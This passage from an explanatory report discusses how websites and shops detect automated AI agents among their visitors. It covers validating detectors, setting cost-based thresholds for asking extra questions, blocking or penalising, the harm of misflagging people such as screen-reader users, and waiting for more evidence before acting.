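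Checking addresses removes many fakes, and cryptographic signatures are better where agents use them. But signed agents are not a representative sample of all agents, since an operator who wants to avoid detection won't sign. To estimate error rates, analysts should also run agents and scripts themselves, as *FP-Agent* did, giving each visitor a secret address. They should include many different scripts, because more visits by the same five programs would add little information.

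### Where to set the threshold

Turning a score into a decision requires choosing a threshold. In an earlier version of the intrusion paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. The curve runs from a threshold that flags nothing to one that flags everything. A looser threshold catches more intrusions but raises more false alarms, so no threshold is best for every purpose.

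The choice depends on what mistakes cost. Let F be the cost of acting against someone who isn't an agent, and M the cost of failing to act against an agent. If the probability of an agent is p, acting is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F. The threshold is therefore

p = F / (F + M)

Suppose a missed agent costs a shop $20 on average. The other costs below are also invented.

| Response | Cost if the visitor isn't an agent | Threshold |
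|---|---|---|
| Ask an extra question | $0.40 | 2% |
| Block the account | $200 | 91% |
| Seek a legal penalty | $10,000 | 99.8% |

In the staged example, a flag from page traces alone gives a 3% probability, enough for an extra question. Accounts that the reviewer confirms average 92%, barely enough for a block. The office account, at 97%, would still be well short of the threshold for a penalty.

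A shop that counts only its own losses will set the threshold for blocking too low, because it leaves out the harm to people it blocks by mistake. A blind customer whose screen reader looks like automation may lose access to a service they need and be unable to prove they are human. They are also likely to be flagged elsewhere. A quick way to appeal reduces this harm, but the appeal should not require them to pass the test they have already failed.

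The harm from missing an agent also depends on what the agent does. In 85% of the agent visits in Cequence's October sample, the agent only read pages or compared products. In about one in seven, it went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. Cequence recommends saving extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to account control. *Proof-of-Agentness* similarly proposes setting a separate required score for each protected operation and letting visitors who fall short take a challenge instead of refusing them.

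HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) points out that a shopping assistant and an automated fraud operation may browse and check out in the same way. In that case, labeling the visitor correctly would not be enough to decide whether to block it or to estimate how much harm a miss would do.

The observer can also wait for more evidence before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma of acting on every signal, which is expensive when intruders are rare, or ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. A shop could likewise gather more evidence while a suspicious account browses, and decide what to do only when the account tries to spend money. Waiting makes sense if the next few visits will cost little and are likely to distinguish an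 agent from its look-alikes. A bank has less reason to wait, because the next visit might empty a customer's account.
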